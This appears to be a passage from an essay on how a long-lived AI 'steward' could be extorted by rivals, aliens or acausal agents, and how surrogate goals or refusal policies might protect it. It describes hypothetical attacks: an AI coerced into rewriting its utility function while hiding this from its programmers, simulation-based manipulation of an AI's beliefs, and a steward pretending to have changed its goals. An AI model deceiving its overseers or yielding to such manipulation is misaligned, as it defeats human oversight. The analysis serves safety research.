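MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves. These people could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Laws might help, but existing blackmail laws don't cover every threat of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that covered them all, or that such a system would last.

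### Where expanding civilizations meet

Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens, who might already be stronger than the steward when they first meet it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when this could happen. It models "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there.

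The model assumes that life must pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet completes them within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear late, on long-lived planets, which makes humans look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have appeared before they arrived.

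We don't see any grabby civilizations, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that such civilizations expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light. At that speed, one close enough for us to see would probably have reached us already. They estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

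In their model, two civilizations stop expanding where they meet. The model includes no wars, deals or threats, so it gives a date for contact but no prediction of what would follow.

The date also depends on the assumption that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without visibly changing whole galaxies. An empty-looking sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby, and a steward might meet aliens sooner than the model suggests. Hanson and colleagues also allow that alien territory may look only subtly different and that aliens may expand more slowly.

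### Threats across light-years

Suppose an extortionist lives 1,000 light-years from the steward and sends a demand by radio. If the steward refuses, events unfold as follows.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The extortionist sends its demand |
| 1,000 | The demand arrives, and the steward refuses |
| 2,000 | The extortionist learns of the refusal |
| 3,000 | The earliest date at which it can punish the steward |

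If the two sides are 1,000 light-years apart, a question and its answer take 2,000 years, and the answer is 1,000 years old when it arrives. Neither side can check what the other wants now or whether the other still considers itself bound by an old commitment. The steward could send a complete copy of its code, but it couldn't prove that it was still running that code or that it ever had been.

Delay could make threats less credible. Suppose there is a 2% chance in each century that the extortionist loses power or changes its mind. If it hears of the refusal 20 centuries after making the threat, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that it is still willing and able to act. A threat that would have a 12% chance of being carried out without the delay has an 8% chance with it. If the steward would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, it would give in at 12% but refuse at 8%.

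But if Finnveden and colleagues are right, an extortionist could lock in its goals too, and its threat would be as credible after 2,000 years as on the day it was made. The technology that keeps a steward loyal could therefore also make extortion across light-years more effective.

Distance is a serious problem for surrogate goals. If a steward adopts and announces one in year 0, an extortionist 1,000 light-years away learns about it in year 1,000, and its first redirected threat arrives in year 2,000. Any threat that arrives before then is against the original goal. For aliens 200 million light-years away, the delay would be at least 400 million years. The steward would therefore have to adopt its surrogate goal long before it met anyone, and announcing the goal would also reveal the steward's existence to everyone within range.

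The delay is much shorter at a border, where the two civilizations' outposts are neighbours. The aliens could examine the steward's local outpost closely, but the outpost might be unable to ask home for instructions. Olson (2022) calculates in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that if a civilization expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it finally occupies can never reach home, because the universe is expanding.

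Olson's figure is for a civilization that nobody stops. Neighbours would halt a grabby civilization earlier, so more of it could stay in touch, though messages might still take many millions of years. The steward would therefore have to give its outposts a policy on extortion before sending them out. Finnveden and colleagues think distant colonies could keep the original goals and settle later differences by a procedure fixed in advance. If every outpost had the same policy, aliens who inspected one would learn something about the others, but they might still suspect that the steward had built that outpost to impress inspectors.

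Some agents are too far away to send a threat. The figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply that light leaving us today can only ever reach galaxies now within about 16.7 billion light-years. This assumes the dark energy driving the universe's expansion stays constant.

### Threats without contact

Some researchers worry that even an agent that can never contact the steward could extort it. They start from acausal trade, in which two agents cooperate without exchanging messages because each can predict what the other will do. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates this with two players who can simulate each other's brains. Each can check that the other will cooperate, so both do.

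In acausal extortion, the steward works out that some distant agent will do terrible things unless the steward complies. The agent does them because it predicted that the steward would reason this way. It can't harm the steward itself, but it can harm other things the steward cares about, for example by creating beings who suffer.

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives an example in *Modeling distant superintelligences*. An AI imagines an alien superintelligence that wants only paperclips. The AI concludes that the alien will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own utility function to fill the universe with paperclips and hides this from its programmers. Demanding a change of goals makes sense for such an alien because it is too far away to collect a ransom.

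*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a related attack on an AI's beliefs about where it is. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI like ours. Suppose it runs a million, and our AI realizes this but can't tell whether it is one of them. If our AI considers itself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it puts the chance that it is the original at about one in a million.

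The possibility of being in a simulation matters if the AI's goal refers to its surroundings. An AI that wants to do what its programmers want might decide that its "programmers" are whoever runs the simulation. Simulating an early AI would take very few resources compared with everything that AI might later control. The attack also requires the AI to think about distant superintelligences and to expect them to choose their actions based on how it will reason about them.

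Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky credits with noticing the security problem, is less worried. In comments on the page, he calls it pretty futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering such scenarios, and he expects simpler precautions to work. He also thinks it is a mistake for an AI to treat every copy as equally likely. In his view, if an AI acts a hundred times as though it were in a simulation and is wrong each time, it should learn to stop doing so.

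A reply on the Arbital page points out that the distant superintelligence would have a reason to actually run the simulations. The AI's belief might then be true, so a safeguard that only corrects false beliefs wouldn't help. Christiano's answer works best when the AI gets many chances to learn, but an attacker could make the simulations match reality until a single crucial decision, leaving the AI nothing to learn from beforehand.

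Arbital recommends that early AIs with limited tasks not think about aliens at all. A critic replied that any AI able to simulate a hostile superintelligence would already be thinking about how it thinks, and would need an accurate sense of its own weaknesses anyway. The answer was that a design might deliberately restrict a powerful AI to a fraction of its abilities, while a hostile mind it simulated would not be restricted. Whoever is right about early systems, a steward can't avoid thinking about aliens forever, because it may meet them.

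A more basic objection is that the many possible distant agents would make different demands. If one would punish the steward for making paperclips and another, equally likely, would punish it for not making them, the two threats cancel out. The steward would be under pressure only if some demands were more common or backed by stronger threats than others.

A surrogate goal could in principle deflect these threats too, but the distant agent would have to predict what the surrogate was. An obvious surrogate would therefore work better than an arbitrary one, such as a goal about a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across.

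In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) describes a similar kind of influence in friendlier terms. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", the powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be alien superintelligences or, if our world is a simulation, the people running it. The host could influence the inhabitants of places it doesn't control by predicting how they will act and, depending on the prediction, changing things they care about elsewhere.

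Bostrom argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms, as a visitor follows the rules of somebody's house. These norms could protect a steward if they forbade extortion. But if the host harms beings only to pressure agents who would otherwise ignore it, then obeying it out of self-interest means giving in to a threat. A steward that does whatever it thinks powerful beings want would be very easy to extort.

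The host also may not have any common norms. Bostrom allows that its members might be in conflict. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that his framework needs better support for its assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and whether they would come to think alike.

### Paying, adding a goal or giving one up

Whoever makes the threat, the steward might pay and keep its goals, add a surrogate goal, or change its core goals because the threatener demands it. The table compares how well these responses serve the steward's original goals, where R is the ransom, T the threatened harm and P the chance that the threatener is serious.

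| Response | What it costs | Whether the steward can reverse it | When the steward would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and keep its goals | The ransom | It can refuse next time | When R is less than P·T |
| Add a surrogate goal | Little if the goal is well designed, but ransoms continue | Possibly not, since it now cares about the surrogate | In advance, if threateners will learn of it and believe it |
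| Change core goals on demand | Part or all of what it would have achieved | Probably not, since the new goals favour keeping themselves | When the expected harm is worse and the threatener won't accept payment |

Suppose that, by the steward's original goals, its future is worth 100 if nobody interferes and 0 if nothing good or bad ever happens again. If it completely adopts goals that its present self considers worthless, it loses 100. It would agree to this only if P·T exceeded 100. At P = 30%, the threatened harm T would have to exceed 333, which means a future worth less than −233.

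A steward that only wanted to create beautiful music could never face such a threat. The worst anyone could do is destroy all its music, a loss of 100, and it would rather risk that than give up everything for certain. Caring about suffering is among the values people would most want in a steward, but it also leaves the steward most exposed. Such a steward can face futures much worse than an empty one, so an extortionist could have enough leverage to make it surrender completely.

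A surrogate goal would not make the steward less willing to surrender, because it helps only when the steward refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat. Capping how bad an outcome can count at a loss of 100 would prevent a complete surrender in this example, but the steward would then ignore differences between very bad futures.

An extortionist might demand only part of the steward's future, such as a 10% weight for the extortionist's goals in all the steward's decisions. If the steward divides its resources in proportion to these weights, it gives up as much as it would by handing over 10% of them forever. But it could stop handing over resources once the threat had passed, whereas a steward that had adopted the new goals would have a reason to keep them. By its original standards, the steward should therefore offer resources before it offers to change its goals.

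The steward could also build a separate AI with the extortionist's goals and give it 10% of the resources. The extortionist would get the same benefit, and the steward's goals would not change. A steward should agree to change its goals only if the extortionist refused this arrangement too.

Distance affects what an extortionist would ask for. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Convergence and Compromise* that making goods locally might take fewer resources than importing them across cosmic distances. An extortionist 1,000 light-years away might therefore want the steward to make something at the steward's own location. Since checking that the steward had complied would take thousands of years, the extortionist would prefer a steward that wanted to make it.

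A distant extortionist can't easily verify that the steward has changed its goals. The steward could claim to have changed them and carry on as before, at least until the extortionist looked closely. Demands to change core goals are more dangerous when they come from rivals at home or aliens at a border, who may be able to inspect the steward's code.

Agents can also change their goals voluntarily. *The Hour I First Believed* describes "values handshakes", a proposed form of trade in which two superintelligences adopt a compromise between their goals instead of fighting. The compromise is trade if the steward gains from it compared with never having met the other side, but extortion if the other side prepared for war only to force it. The steward may end up with the same new goals in either case.

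### A hundred small concessions

A steward could lose most of what it has without ever making a large concession. If it gives up 1% of its remaining resources in each of 100 encounters, it keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of them. After 1,000 encounters, it keeps about 0.004%.

Each payment could still be sensible. Suppose every extortionist has a 5% chance of being serious and threatens to destroy 40% of what the steward has left. Refusing a demand would then lose the steward an average of 2% of what it has left, twice as much as paying would. If the steward refused all 100 demands and the extortionists kept coming anyway, it could expect to keep only about 13% of what it started with.

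With these numbers, a steward that always refuses does better than one that always pays if refusing prevents at least 51 of the 100 threats. This assumes that the encounters are independent and that paying doesn't attract more of them. If paying does attract more, the case for refusing is stronger.

A surrogate goal wouldn't stop these losses, because the steward would still pay every ransom.

The steward may have fewer than 100 encounters under the grabby-aliens model. If expanding civilizations press against one another roughly like soap bubbles, each has about 14 neighbours. Conceding 1% of what it has left to each neighbour would leave the steward with 87%. It would reach 100 encounters only if the same neighbours kept coming back, which they are more likely to do if the steward gives in.

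How much value a steward loses when it loses resources depends on its goals. Bostrom thinks most people would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy for their goals to a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. A steward with such values that controlled a million galaxies might hardly mind losing 630,000 of them. The loss would matter much more to a steward that wanted as many happy lives as possible.

Conceding goals is worse than conceding resources. If the steward gives 1% of the weight in its decisions to each of 100 extortionists' goals in turn, its original goals again end up with 37%. After the 69th concession, most of the weight belongs to goals that extortionists imposed, and the steward judges later demands by this mixture. A steward that had conceded resources instead would be poorer, but it would still judge every new demand by its original goals.

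### Locking in a refusal

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to keep an institution's goals from drifting. When the institution faces an important decision, it could start fresh copies of an AI with the original goals, inform them in different ways and let them discuss what to do. It could also use majority votes to cancel out random changes. Monitoring tools might detect a large change in an AI's goals without exposing the supervisor to whatever caused it.

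These safeguards would work well against an extortionist who tried to corrupt the steward with clever arguments, but much less well against one who made a serious threat. A fresh copy with the original goals would compare the demand with the expected harm and vote to surrender if that was the lesser evil. The safeguards detect changes that the original goals don't support, and in this case those goals would support surrender.

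The steward could instead lock in a policy of never giving in to threats. If extortionists knew about the policy and believed it, they would have little reason to threaten the steward.

The policy should work especially well against agents that never make contact. Such an agent can gain from a threat only by predicting that the steward will give in. If it predicts accurately, it knows that the steward won't, so a threat would waste resources. An agent that predicts badly might still carry out its threat, but the steward has little reason to believe that complying would influence that agent.

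Aliens the steward might actually meet are harder to deter. News of the policy takes 1,000 years to reach an extortionist 1,000 light-years away, and threats sent before then will still arrive. Other extortionists may have committed to their threats before they heard of the policy, as happens in commitment races. Some may think the steward is bluffing and test it, and some may want to hurt it anyway.

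Distance also makes it harder to tell threats from offers. Suppose aliens say they will settle an empty star cluster near the border unless the steward sends them energy. If they were going to settle it anyway, this is an offer, and refusing could leave both sides much worse off. If they chose the cluster only because the steward cares about it, this is extortion. The evidence of their original plans may be thousands of light-years away.

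If a steward locks in a mistaken definition of a threat, the mistake could last as long as the steward does. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, even if that halted progress in philosophy. Such a ban might protect a steward from acausal demands, but it could also prevent the steward from ever working out a better definition.

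Baumann's advice to adopt a surrogate goal before hardening applies here too. But it would help only if the aliens learned of the goal in time and believed that an AI they may never have inspected really cared about it.
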